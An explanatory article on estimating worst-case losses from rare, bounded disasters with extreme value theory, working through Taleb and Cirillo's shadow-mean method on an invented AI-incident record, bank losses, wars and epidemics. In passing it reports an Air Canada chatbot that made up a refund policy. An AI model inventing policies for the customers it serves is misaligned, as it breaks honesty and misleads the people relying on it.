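# Estimating the worst losses from AI when incident reports are few and losses have a ceiling

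## What is being estimated, and why does the average of past incidents mislead?

Estimating the severity of catastrophes means working out how much harm a rare disaster could do, usually from records of mostly small ones. Insurers, seismologists and scholars of war do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a data set. Their main difficulty is that some hazards have a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but still account for most of the total harm. For these hazards, the average of past events can be far below the true average because the events that would raise it have not happened yet.

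Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a correction for hazards whose losses look unbounded in the data but have a high ceiling. A war, for instance, cannot kill more people than are alive. They later applied the correction to wars and epidemics. AI looks like a natural next case because most of the recorded harms are small, while some researchers warn of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for AI incidents, so we don't yet know whether the method could work there.

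### Frequency, severity and the mean above a threshold

Frequency is how often incidents happen, per year or per unit of use. Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured in deaths or money. The quantity to estimate is the mean severity above a threshold L, which is the average severity, over a very long run, of only the incidents worse than L (the exceedances).

Insurers make the same separation. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) write a total payout as the sum of N claims, where both N and the size of each claim are uncertain. The expected yearly harm from large incidents is the expected number of incidents above the threshold in a year multiplied by their mean severity. A threshold is used because large and small incidents seldom follow the same distribution, and a mean severity is hard to interpret unless the threshold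 is known.

AI incidents may already be getting more severe without becoming more frequent. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examine how insurers could cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. They find that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. Their examples run from an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, which they date to 2022, to a growing number of wrongful death suits in 2026. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds a weaker version of this pattern for autonomous vehicles. The number of incidents had levelled off, but a score that weights each incident by severity still drifted upwards. That trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.078, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and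 the score reflects few severe incidents, since 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three substantial.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses plane crashes to explain why the distinction matters. An ordinary crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, so safety work can focus on making crashes rarer. If some kind of crash could kill everybody who had ever flown, the useful measure would be the size of the event, not the number of crashes.

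### The Pareto tail

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Given that an incident exceeds L, the chance that its severity X exceeds some larger value x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

The tail exponent α sets how quickly large incidents become rarer as severity increases. A lower α means a heavier tail. When α = 2, incidents ten times as severe are a hundred times rarer, but when α = 0.6, they are only about four times rarer (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

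The value of α determines whether the mean is finite. A mean adds up severities, each weighted by its probability. At α = 0.6, each tenfold step up in severity multiplies the harm by ten but divides the probability by only about four, so it adds about two and a half times as much to the mean as the step below it. If severity has no upper limit, the mean is therefore infinite. The same is true for every α at or below 1, because the contributions never shrink. When α is above 1, they shrink with each step and the mean is αL/(α − 1).

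Any real list of losses has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that if such data were collected many times, the averages would vary widely and occasionally be enormous, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the next. The largest of n observations also tends to grow in proportion to n^(1/α), which is faster than n when α is below 1, and this raises the sample mean. At α = 0.6, a record ten times as long typically has a mean nearly five times as high, even though the hazard is the same.

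As AI use spreads and more incidents are recorded, the largest loss so far should grow even if the tail of the loss distribution stays the same. The progression from refund policies to wrongful death suits is therefore weaker evidence of a thickening tail than it looks. Trout and colleagues have other reasons for concern, though, including experiments in which AI capabilities improve faster than reliability.

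### What a ceiling changes

Real losses have limits. Flood damage cannot exceed the value of the buildings in the area, and a death toll cannot exceed the world's population. If the limit is H, the tenfold steps stop at H, so the sum ends and the mean is finite whatever the value of α. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) defend using infinite-mean models even though the world's money is finite, because such models often fit the data better and because capping the tail or swapping in a lighter one can give varying or even misleading results.

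A distant ceiling also leaves almost no trace in the data. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a tail ending at H is practically the same curve as one that never ends until severities come close to H. A nearby ceiling is easier to see, as Albrecher and Beirlant show with German flood losses from 1980 to 2013. The 15 largest losses bend away from the power law, which allows an estimate of the upper limit, at 0.28% of the value of the building stock. No recorded death toll from technology comes anywhere near the world's population, so the ceiling for deaths has to come from outside the data.

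Even when the mean is finite, the average of a sample can be far from it. Sokolov and Eliazar (2009), in *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws*, worked out how sample averages behave when α lies between 0 and 1 and a finite population cuts off the tail. Over all possible samples, the sample mean is right on average, but only because a few gross overestimates balance a great many underestimates. When m members are sampled from a much larger population of M, the median sample mean is only (m/M)^(1/α − 1) times the true mean. At α = 0.6, sampling one member in a thousand typically gives about a hundredth of the true mean. At α = 0.5, which they could solve exactly, sampling the same fraction overshoots the true mean about 2% of the time. Someone who has only one sample will therefore probably underestimate the mean.

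An exponent slightly above 1 would not help much. Taleb tabulates how many observations it takes to make a sample mean as stable as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution (the bell curve). For a one-sided tail with α = 9/8, where the mean is finite even without a ceiling, it takes about 190 trillion. The table gives no number for α = 1.

### Estimating the tail exponent

The exponent is much easier to estimate than the mean, because the estimate uses the logarithms of the severities, and one enormous event has a modest logarithm. If severities follow a Pareto tail, the values of ln(x/L) average 1/α in the long run. So take the average of those logarithms in the record and invert it:

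α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/L)

Here n is the number of exceedances, xᵢ is the severity of each one, and the hat on α marks an estimate. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, obtain this formula by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. It is equivalent to the Hill estimator, a standard tool of extreme value theory. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to stray by chance, is about α̂/√n. (Their own symbol α stands for a number larger by one, so an exponent of 1.6 in their notation is 0.6 here.)

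The formula returns an answer for any list of numbers above L, whether or not the severities follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues stress that a small data set can appear to follow a power law when it does not.

### A record of 20 incidents

As an invented example, suppose a record holds 20 AI incidents that each killed more than L = 10 people, and the logarithms ln(xᵢ/10) add up to 33.3. The estimate is α̂ = 20/33.3 = 0.6, with a standard error of 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. Two standard errors either way give a range from roughly 0.33 to 0.87. The ceiling H is 8.3 billion, the world population in 2026 according to IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026).

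An exponent of 0.6 is low, but estimates for other hazards are similar. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber incidents, and of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses. Those losses are mostly measured in money, so the estimates make the invented figure plausible but don't support using it for deaths.

Now suppose that 0.6 is the true exponent and that the incidents are independent of one another. Half of all exceedances kill fewer than 32 people. The probability that all 20 stay below some severity x is [1 − (L/x)^α]^20. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives

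x = 10 × (1 − 0.5^(1/20))^(−1/0.6) ≈ 2,800

In a typical record, the deadliest incident would have killed about 2,800 people. In a quarter of such records it would have killed fewer than about 900, and in another quarter more than about 12,000.

The mean of a sample of 20 incidents is typically a few hundred deaths (median near 260). The worst incident contributes 140 of those (2,800/20), and the other 19 contribute most of the rest.

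The true mean is far higher. The simplest way to impose the ceiling is hard truncation, which cuts the Pareto tail off at H and spreads the removed probability over the rest of the range. The mean is then

α/(1 − α) × L^α × (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / (1 − (L/H)^α) ≈ 55,000 deaths

Other ways of imposing the ceiling change this figure, but it stays in the tens of thousands. The typical sample mean is too low by a factor of about 200. The table shows where the missing deaths are.

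| Severity above | Chance for a single exceedance | Chance that a record of 20 holds one | Share of the true mean from such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 1 in 16 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 deaths | 1 in 250 | 8% | 99% |
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 97% |
| 100 million deaths | 1 in 17,000 | 0.1% | 83% |

Each incident above the threshold has a one in a thousand chance of killing more than a million people, so the chance that at least one of the 20 kills that many is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. But events of that size make up 97% of the true mean. For the sample mean to reach 55,000, the 20 incidents would have to kill 1.1 million people in total, which nearly always takes a single event of about that size. Taleb uses "the hidden part" for the part of the mean that comes from events larger than the largest one observed. When the largest observed event killed 2,800 people,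 the hidden part is more than 99% of the mean.

More data would correct this problem only slowly. The record would need about 700 exceedances to have an even chance of including one with more than a million deaths. Waiting for that many is a poor way to learn about a risk that people hope to prevent.

We can estimate α from ordinary incidents and H from the size of the world's population, without having seen such an event. Taleb and Cirillo use both to calculate what they call a shadow mean, which is based on the fitted tail instead of the sample average. The extrapolation is very long, since 20 incidents, most of them with fewer than 100 deaths, are used to estimate the odds of events many thousands of times larger. We still have to test whether a known ceiling and a fitted tail can make up for the lack of events that large in the record.

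## How does the method for losses with a distant ceiling work?

Taleb and Cirillo stretch the scale of severities so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fit an ordinary unbounded tail to the stretched values, and then convert that tail back into deaths or money. The mean can be infinite on the stretched scale, but it is always finite after the conversion. They call this finite value the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

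### Moving the ceiling to infinity

Let y be the severity of an incident, L the threshold and H the ceiling. The transformation is

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where ln is the natural logarithm and z is the dual variable. If severity means deaths and H is the world's population, H − y is the number of people still alive after the incident, so the fraction inside the logarithm is very nearly the share of humanity that survives. At the threshold (y = L) the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and z = L. As y approaches H, the fraction shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit and z goes to infinity. Each halving of the number of survivors adds the same amount to z, namely H ln 2, or 5.75 billion when H is 8.3 billion.

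Far below the ceiling, z and y are almost equal. Expanding the logarithm for small y/H gives

z ≈ y + y²/(2H)

and the second term is tiny unless y is a sizeable fraction of H. The table uses the inputs of the invented record (L = 10, H = 8.3 billion).

| Deaths (y) | Dual variable (z) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 2,800 | less than a thousandth of a death |
| 1 million | 1,000,060 | 0.006% |
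| 100 million | 100.6 million | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.07 billion | 7% |
| 4.15 billion (half of everyone) | 5.75 billion | 39% |
| 8.2 billion | 36.7 billion | 347% |
| everyone but one person | 190 billion | about 2,200% |

The first row is the deadliest incident in a typical record of 20. The transformation makes a negligible difference even when the data include far larger events. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted the same tail to war deaths before and after the transformation. They estimated the shape parameter ξ (1/α) at 1.587 before and 1.592 after, each with a standard error of about 0.13. The transformation matters only in the part of the tail where there are no observations.

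To go back from the dual variable to the severity, solve the first formula for y:

y = H − (H − L) e^(−(z − L)/H)

### Fitting the tail

If the transformation hardly changes the data, why bother with it? The reason is a theorem about what lies above a high threshold, which Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Take a random quantity Z and a threshold u, and look only at the values above u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, for a large class of distributions, the excess over the threshold follows a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely as u rises:

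P(Z − u > w | Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here w is the amount above the threshold, and the scale parameter σ sets the size of a typical excess. The tail follows a power law when ξ is positive, is exponential when ξ is zero, and stops at a finite value when ξ is negative.

*Extreme-value statistics of curl-of-vorticity precursor peaks in perturbed Taylor-Green vortex turbulence* (2026), a fluid dynamics paper, sets out the method's conditions in an appendix. The observations should be independent draws from one distribution. That distribution has to lie in a maximum domain of attraction, meaning that the largest of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a distribution that approaches a fixed form as n grows. Nearly all commonly used continuous distributions meet this condition, and Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) point out in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* that it requires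 much less than knowing the distribution itself.

The threshold also has to be high, because the theorem describes a limit. At any threshold an analyst can use, the generalized Pareto curve is only an approximation, and Padoan and Rizzelli note that this remains true however large the sample is. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer observations to fit, and analysts have no agreed way to balance the two. They look for the point on a graph above which the average excess grows in a straight line, or use rules of thumb such as keeping the top 5% of losses.

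The theorem applies as the threshold approaches the top of the range, which for deaths is H. A quantity with a finite upper bound cannot have a positive ξ in that limit so, strictly speaking, fitting a power law to y contradicts the theorem that is supposed to justify it. The dual variable has no upper bound, so its ξ can be positive. For this reason, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, insist that the fit must use the dual values, although the raw values would give practically the same parameters.

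This makes the argument consistent but adds no evidence. The theorem applies to z as the threshold goes to infinity, so it does not establish that the tail keeps the same shape from the recorded incidents to billions of deaths.

If the tail is exactly Pareto, the generalized Pareto formula is exact at every threshold. The scale is then σ = L/α, and the formula reduces to (L/z)^α, the power law used to generate the invented record. In that record, ασ = L = 10 and σ is about 16.7. With real data, analysts normally estimate σ and ξ together by maximum likelihood. This allows for tails that bend near the threshold before they straighten out, but it makes the estimate of ξ less certain.

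### From the fitted tail to a mean

The last step is to convert the fitted tail back to the original scale and take its mean. For any positive quantity, the mean is the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each value. On the dual scale, the area under the generalized Pareto curve is infinite when α is at or below 1. Converting back to y puts one extra factor inside the integral:

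shadow mean = L + (1 − L/H) ∫₀^∞ e^(−w/H) (1 + w/(ασ))^(−α) dw

The new factor is e^(−w/H). It is almost exactly 1 for excesses far below the ceiling, drops to 0.37 when w = H, and is close to zero at several times H. So the tail counts in full over the range where events are possible and fades out beyond it, which makes the integral finite for every α. Taleb and Cirillo give the result in closed form:

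shadow mean = L + (H − L) e^x x^α Γ(1 − α, x), where x = ασ/H

L is the threshold, H the ceiling, α the tail exponent and σ the scale of the fitted tail. The number x compares the scale of the tail with the ceiling and is usually tiny. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms (2.718...). Γ(s, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1) e^(−t) from t = x to infinity, which any statistical package can compute. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, found a misprint in the epidemic paper's version of the formula, so it is safer to copy it from the war or bank papers.

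When α is below 1 and the ceiling is distant, a much simpler expression is nearly as good. Since x is close to zero, e^x is close to 1, and the integral that defines the gamma function can start from zero, which turns it into the ordinary gamma function Γ(1 − α). H − L is practically H. What remains is

shadow mean ≈ L + Γ(1 − α) (ασ)^α H^(1 − α)

The mean therefore grows with the ceiling, H, to the power 1 − α. At α = 0.6, doubling the ceiling raises the mean by about a third, and a tenfold increase in the ceiling multiplies the mean by 2.5. The mean depends more on the ceiling when the tail is heavier, meaning α is smaller. At α = 0.3, the same tenfold increase multiplies the mean by five.

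The approximation becomes inaccurate as α approaches 1. The full formula still works when α is above 1, and as H grows, the mean levels off at L + ασ/(α − 1), the value for a tail with no ceiling. When α is well above 1, the ceiling hardly affects the mean.

### The shadow mean of the invented record

For the record of 20 incidents, α = 0.6, ασ = 10 and H = 8.3 billion, so

10 + Γ(0.4) × 10^0.6 × (8.3 billion)^0.4 ≈ 10 + 2.218 × 3.98 × 9,282 ≈ 82,000 deaths

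The full formula differs from this by about 25 deaths. A typical sample mean for such a record was about 260 deaths, so the shadow mean is about 300 times higher.

About 98% of the 82,000 comes from events with more than a million deaths, and about 40% comes from events with more than 5.2 billion. The latter are the events whose dual value is larger than H, and their chance is roughly 1 in 225,000. The calculation uses the 20 incidents only to estimate an exponent and a scale.

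The shadow mean is useful for estimating average losses over the long run, but it is a poor guide to the size of the next loss because most losses above the threshold are still small. If two incidents a year exceeded the threshold, the expected toll would be 164,000 deaths a year, yet in more than half of all years neither incident would kill more than 100 people.

Cirillo and Taleb estimate the mean loss across incidents of every size by combining the shadow mean above the threshold with the sample mean below it, weighting each by its share of the incidents. The sample mean is safe to use below the threshold because no single loss there can be large enough to dominate it.

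### Quantiles and expected shortfall

A quantile is the severity that a given share of exceedances stays below. Banks call it value at risk. The transformation keeps incidents in the same order, so the quantile of y is simply the quantile of z converted back. If p is the share, then

z_p = L + ασ((1 − p)^(−1/α) − 1)

and the conversion formula turns z_p into deaths. For the invented record, 99% of exceedances kill fewer than about 21,500 people and 99.9% kill fewer than about a million. An unbounded Pareto tail gives the same two figures to within 60 deaths. The ceiling shows up only at extreme levels. For the worst exceedance in a million, the unbounded tail gives 100 billion deaths, twelve times the number of people alive. After the conversion, the figure is the whole population except for about 49,000 survivors.

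Expected shortfall is the average of all losses above some chosen level v, which is often a quantile. Without a ceiling it exists only when ξ is below 1. Padoan and Rizzelli give it, far out in a heavy tail, as the quantile divided by 1 − ξ, a figure that grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. With a ceiling it always exists, and it needs no new theory. The generalized Pareto distribution has a property called threshold stability: if the threshold rises by some amount d, the shape stays the same and the scale grows by ξd. The expected shortfall is therefore the shadow mean at a higher threshold:

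v + (H − v) e^x x^α Γ(1 − α, x), where now x = (ασ + z_v − L)/H

and z_v is the dual value of v. In the invented record, the worst 1% of exceedances kill 8.2 million people on average. The median for the same worst 1% is only about 68,000.

### Banks' operational losses

*Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) applies the method to banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, lawsuits, failed systems and damage to buildings rather than from bad loans or falling markets. One example is the $6 billion that Société Générale lost through fraudulent trading. The ceiling is the bank's capitalization, since a bank cannot lose more than it is worth.

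Cirillo and Taleb had no loss data of their own, so they started from a 2004 study by Moscadelli at the Bank of Italy, which covered about 47,000 losses at 89 banks and fitted a generalized Pareto tail to each of eight lines of business. The estimated ξ was above 1 in six of the eight, significantly so in three, which meant an infinite mean and no usable expected shortfall. Cirillo and Taleb treated Moscadelli's parameters as if they came from a fit to the dual variable, which is a reasonable shortcut because y and z are nearly identical in the data. They then set H at 100 billion euros to represent a large international bank.

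The table gives their results, in millions of euros, for the three lines with a significantly infinite mean. Moscadelli had reported a median for the losses above the 99% quantile because the mean was infinite.

| Line of business | ξ | 99% quantile, no ceiling | 99% quantile, with ceiling | Median loss above it, no ceiling | Expected shortfall, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 1.19 | 9.743 | 9.738 | 19.0 | 191 |
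| Trading and sales | 1.17 | 3.178 | 3.179 | 8.0 | 70 |
| Payment and settlement | 1.23 | 1.518 | 1.519 | 3.9 | 51 |

The quantiles hardly move, as the theory predicts. The expected shortfalls are about nine to thirteen times Moscadelli's medians. Most of this gap, which Cirillo and Taleb present as a strength of their method, is the difference between a mean and a median. The transformation would also leave a median loss of 8 million euros unchanged, because it is so far below the ceiling. The real benefit of the method is that it gives a finite mean, which a regulator may well prefer to a median when working out how much capital a bank needs for its worst losses.

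They also tried a ceiling of 50 billion euros, which lowered the expected shortfall for corporate finance by 13%, from 191 million to 166 million euros, but changed the 99% quantile by only about 500 euros. Asset management, where ξ was 0.85, has a finite mean even without a ceiling. Its expected shortfall was 16.8 million euros with no ceiling, 12.8 million with a ceiling of 100 billion and 11.7 million with a ceiling of 10 billion. So even when the mean is finite, a distant ceiling can reduce the expected shortfall by about a quarter if α is only slightly above 1.

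The bank example covers only the bank's own losses and leaves out the losses its failure causes others. Cirillo and Taleb argue that a loss of 15 billion ruins a bank worth 10 billion no more than a loss of 10 billion does, so the extra 5 billion can be ignored. If an AI developer used its own capital as the ceiling, the estimate would likewise cover only what the developer could lose, and the damage to other people could be much larger. A ceiling for total damage would have to be based on something other than the developer's capital.

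### The case against hard truncation

Taleb and Cirillo transform the losses rather than cutting off the Pareto tail at H, which would be simpler. As explained above, the transformation produces an unbounded variable, to which extreme value theory properly applies. They also object that truncation makes the density drop abruptly to zero at H, because risk measures can become unstable around such a jump. They compare their choice with the standard model of share prices, which cannot fall below zero. That model takes logarithms instead of cutting off a normal distribution at zero. Taleb later published a formula for the truncated mean as well, labelled "less rigorous".

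Another reason to use this transformation is that it contains only L and H, which the analyst knows or assumes in advance rather than estimates. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the same α and σ whether the analyst writes the model in terms of y or z, and tests of how well the curve fits one also apply to the other. Beirlant and colleagues had proposed a different transformation for truncated tails that includes α, so α has to be estimated again after each change.

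These are good reasons to find the transformation convenient, but they don't show that it correctly describes the region near the ceiling. The function is smooth, but the resulting distribution of deaths is not, because its density rises sharply just below H, as Corral shows.

Truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, although they also argued that it would give a higher one, especially when α is below 1. For the invented record, hard truncation gives 55,000 deaths and their method gives 82,000. Corral also finds that truncation gives the lower mean for epidemics.

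Cirillo and Taleb's own test in the bank paper supports the same conclusion, though they don't interpret it that way. They simulated 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, a minimum loss of 100 and a cutoff at 100 million. The true mean was 5,940. The sample mean was 3,516, or 41% too low, and the shadow mean was 5,922. The shadow mean was this close only because two errors happened to cancel. The calculation used the exponent estimated from the sample, 0.82, and with the true exponent of 0.8 the formula gives about 6,900, which is 16% too high. That error is still much smaller than the sample mean's, but the test was favourable because it had 1,000 losses, they followed a power law by construction, and the analysts knew the ceiling exactly.

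## What did the method find for wars and epidemics, and did the findings hold up?

Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average death toll is about twice the recorded average for large wars and about one and a half times the recorded average for large epidemics. Both corrections go in the right direction, but neither figure follows from the parameters they published. The war estimate should be somewhat lower and the epidemic estimate almost three times higher. They also concluded that war shows no sign of declining, a stronger claim than their tests can support.

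### Two thousand years of war

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 armed conflicts between 1 and 2015 AD that each killed more than 3,000 people. The list runs from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State and includes mass killings under Stalin and Mao. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, their later book chapter on the same data, gives a median of 40,000 deaths and a mean of 1.07 million.

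The study of wars rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion so that wars from different centuries could be compared. The Second World War killed about 73 million of the 2.3 billion people then alive, which becomes 228 million. The wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China have the largest rescaled toll, at 1.35 billion, because they killed an estimated 38 million people, or 19% of humanity at the time.

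Rescaling death tolls by world population assumes that wars grow in proportion to that population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that this would mean doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen more violent. He finds little evidence that real conflicts behave this way. Rescaling also increases the death tolls of ancient wars the most, and those tolls are the least certain.

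Nearly 60% of the conflicts have a rescaled toll above 145,000. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a tail above this threshold with an exponent α of about 0.63, so its mean would be infinite without a ceiling. Under this fit, one conflict in a thousand kills at least 4.75 billion people, about two-thirds of humanity. Their list has 504 conflicts since 1500, roughly one a year, so at a constant rate such a war would happen about once every thousand years. The record doesn't contradict this, because a list of 565 conflicts would include only 0.6 wars of that size on average. Without rescaling, the one-in-a-thousand war kills about 800 million.

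Clauset found a similar exponent in very different data, so the very heavy tail doesn't depend on ancient death tolls or on rescaling. He used unrescaled figures from the Correlates of War database, a standard academic source that covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α is about 0.53, and a goodness-of-fit test gave no reason to reject a power law (p = 0.78). A power law is therefore plausible, but other curves might fit as well or better. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) lists eight studies, including one by Cunen and colleagues from 2020, that support the power law Lewis Fry Richardson reported for war deaths in 1948.

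### Recomputing the war estimate

For rescaled death tolls above 145,000, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, 2.1 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. With their published parameters (ξ = 1.5915, σ = 496,668, L = 145,000 and H = 7.2 billion), the formula for the shadow mean gives about 30.5 million, which is 1.7 times the sample mean.

The likely cause is rounding. The formula reproduces the published figure to the last digit if α is 0.6 instead of 0.63 and σ is 497,436, the scale estimated before the transformation. The same inputs also reproduce the published result of 40.4 million for a ceiling of 9 billion. The error is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since moving ξ by one standard error in either direction gives estimates from about 22 to 42 million. But the mean depends strongly on α, since rounding off 0.03 added a fifth to the estimate.

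The estimates for lower thresholds also seem to use the wrong scale. The published shadow means for thresholds of 50,000, 100,000 and 145,000 differ only by the gaps between the thresholds, which suggests that Cirillo and Taleb used the same scale for all three. In a generalized Pareto tail, the scale has to shrink as the threshold falls. The table compares their means, in millions of rescaled deaths, with means recomputed from the fit above 145,000 by adjusting the scale for each threshold.

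| Threshold | Sample mean | Published shadow mean | Published ratio | Recomputed shadow mean | Recomputed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 2.88 | 24.3 | 1.91 |
| 100,000 | 15.2 | 36.8 | 2.43 | 27.7 | 1.83 |
| 145,000 | 17.7 | 36.9 | 2.08 | 30.5 | 1.72 |
| 300,000 | 22.6 | 44.1 | 1.95 | 39.3 | 1.74 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 | 56.5 | 1.96 | 49.1 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 39.5 | 65.5 | 1.85 | 69.4 | 1.76 |

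The last published ratio is also wrong, since 65.5 divided by 39.5 is 1.66. In the published figures, the sample mean looks worst at low thresholds, where it seems too low by a factor of almost three, but the recomputed factor stays between 1.7 and 1.9 at every threshold.

Cirillo and Taleb seem to have changed their view of where the gap between the shadow mean and the sample mean is widest. In the early version of their paper they stress low thresholds, but in the abstract of the 2016 journal version they claim a considerably larger mean only "for large thresholds". Their book chapter fits the revised claim, with a ratio of shadow mean to sample mean of 1.57 above 1 million deaths and 2.38 above 50 million. The means printed beside those ratios are too small by a factor of ten, since conflicts that each killed more than 50 million people cannot average 28 million. After correcting this,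 the chapter's shadow mean above 50 million is 672 million, close to the 677 million from the recomputation.

The sample mean is off by a factor of only two here, compared with about 300 in the invented record of 20 incidents. One reason is that there are far more events, about 330 above the threshold. Another is that the rescaled record already includes the Three Kingdoms wars, which killed 19% of the maximum possible number and alone contribute about 4 million to the sample mean of 17.7 million. Without rescaling, the deadliest war is the Second World War, which killed about 1% of the maximum, and the gap widens to a factor of four. The shadow mean above 25,000 deaths is then about 7.7 million and the sample mean about 1.8 million. The method therefore makes the most difference when no recorded event has come near the ceiling, but that is also when the estimate relies most on extrapolation.

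### A larger correction for epidemics

The epidemic study uses 72 outbreaks that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb compiled the list in April 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about 133,500 people. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for about 40% of all the deaths. For their main estimates, Cirillo and Taleb did not rescale the tolls to today's population, but they say rescaling leads to the same conclusions.

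The tail fitted to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths has an estimated ξ of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This gives a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. When the smaller epidemics are included, the estimated average over all epidemics is 7 million deaths instead of 4.9 million.

These figures seem to combine two different scales. The scale fitted to epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 1.17 million. With that scale and a ceiling of 7.7 billion, the formula gives a shadow mean of about 56.8 million, four times the sample mean. The published shadow mean of 20.1 million requires a scale of about 211,000, which describes the tail as a share of all 72 epidemics, including the two-thirds below the threshold.

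A check supports this explanation. Epidemics above the threshold make up 34.7% of the list, and 34.7% of 56.8 million is 19.7 million. The published figure is therefore close to the mean over all epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb treated it as the mean of only those above the threshold and then averaged in the smaller ones again, which lowered it to 7 million. Their method should give an overall average of about 20 million.

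This makes the case against the sample mean stronger than Cirillo and Taleb claimed, but their estimate of ξ is very uncertain. A ξ of 1, at which an unbounded tail stops having a finite mean, is only 1.2 standard errors below their estimate. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite because of a maximum-to-sum plot and a Hill plot, which shows the estimate of ξ at different thresholds.

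### Power law or log-normal?

The main alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the severity follows a bell curve. If the bell curve is wide, a log-normal looks much like a power law over a limited range of severities. But its apparent α slowly rises as severity increases, so its mean is finite even without a ceiling.

As further evidence of a power law, Cirillo and Taleb plotted the mean excess, which is the average amount by which events above a threshold exceed it. For a power law with a finite mean, the mean excess rises in a straight line as the threshold rises. They also went through the events in order and plotted the largest so far divided by the total so far. If the mean is finite, this maximum-to-sum ratio approaches zero, because no single event makes up much of the total in a long series. For the epidemics, the mean excess rose and the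 ratio stayed well above zero.

Corral (2020) showed in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that neither the mean-excess plot nor the maximum-to-sum plot can distinguish a power law from a log-normal. If α is below 1, the true mean excess is infinite, so a plot of sample averages cannot estimate it. A log-normal also produces a rising mean-excess plot. The maximum-to-sum ratio falls toward zero as the sample grows if the mean is finite, but 72 epidemics are far too few to show this. Corral fitted a log-normal to the epidemic data, simulated ten sets of 72 epidemics from it, and could not distinguish their plots from the real ones.

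The fitted log-normal is extremely wide. The natural logarithm of the death toll has a standard deviation of 3.6, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the death toll by about 37. A sample would need several hundred thousand epidemics to bring the standard error of the sample mean down even to the size of the mean itself.

Corral then compared the fits directly and found that the log-normal describes all 72 epidemics, while a power law is acceptable only for the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. For the 21 deadliest, the log-normal is not significantly better, which would normally favor the simpler power law. But a power law also fits the largest epidemics in simulated log-normal data, on average the top 23. The estimated exponent also rises as it would if the data were log-normal, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 at the highest thresholds.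 Corral got similar results for 1485 to 2000, a period that has fewer gaps in the record and excludes the Black Death.

These tests are stronger evidence against a pure power law than against the model Cirillo and Taleb used. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve, which can bend near its threshold, and only to events above 200,000 deaths. Corral also notes that the Hill estimator cannot give a ξ of zero or below, so a positive value is not evidence for a power law. This objection is sound for the Hill plot in the epidemic paper but weaker for the generalized Pareto fit, which could have given a negative ξ and gave 1.62. Even so, a sample of 25 epidemics from a very wide log-normal could easily produce a similar value.

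Corral thinks a power law is plausible in theory. In a simple model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks stay small when R is below 1 and can grow without limit when it is above 1. When R is exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. Rising deaths prompt people to take measures that bring R down towards 1, so large epidemics may end up near R = 1. Corral warns that this model is highly idealized and cannot replace evidence from data.

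To show how much the choice affects the mean, the table compares estimates of the average final toll of epidemics that pass one million deaths. The two middle rows are new calculations from the published parameters, with a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths.

| Estimate | Average toll |
|---|---|
| Sample mean of 18 epidemics | 21 million |
| Log-normal, cut off at the ceiling | 54 million |
| Generalized Pareto tail, by Cirillo and Taleb's method | 90 million |
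| Log-normal with no ceiling, as reported by Corral | 109 million |
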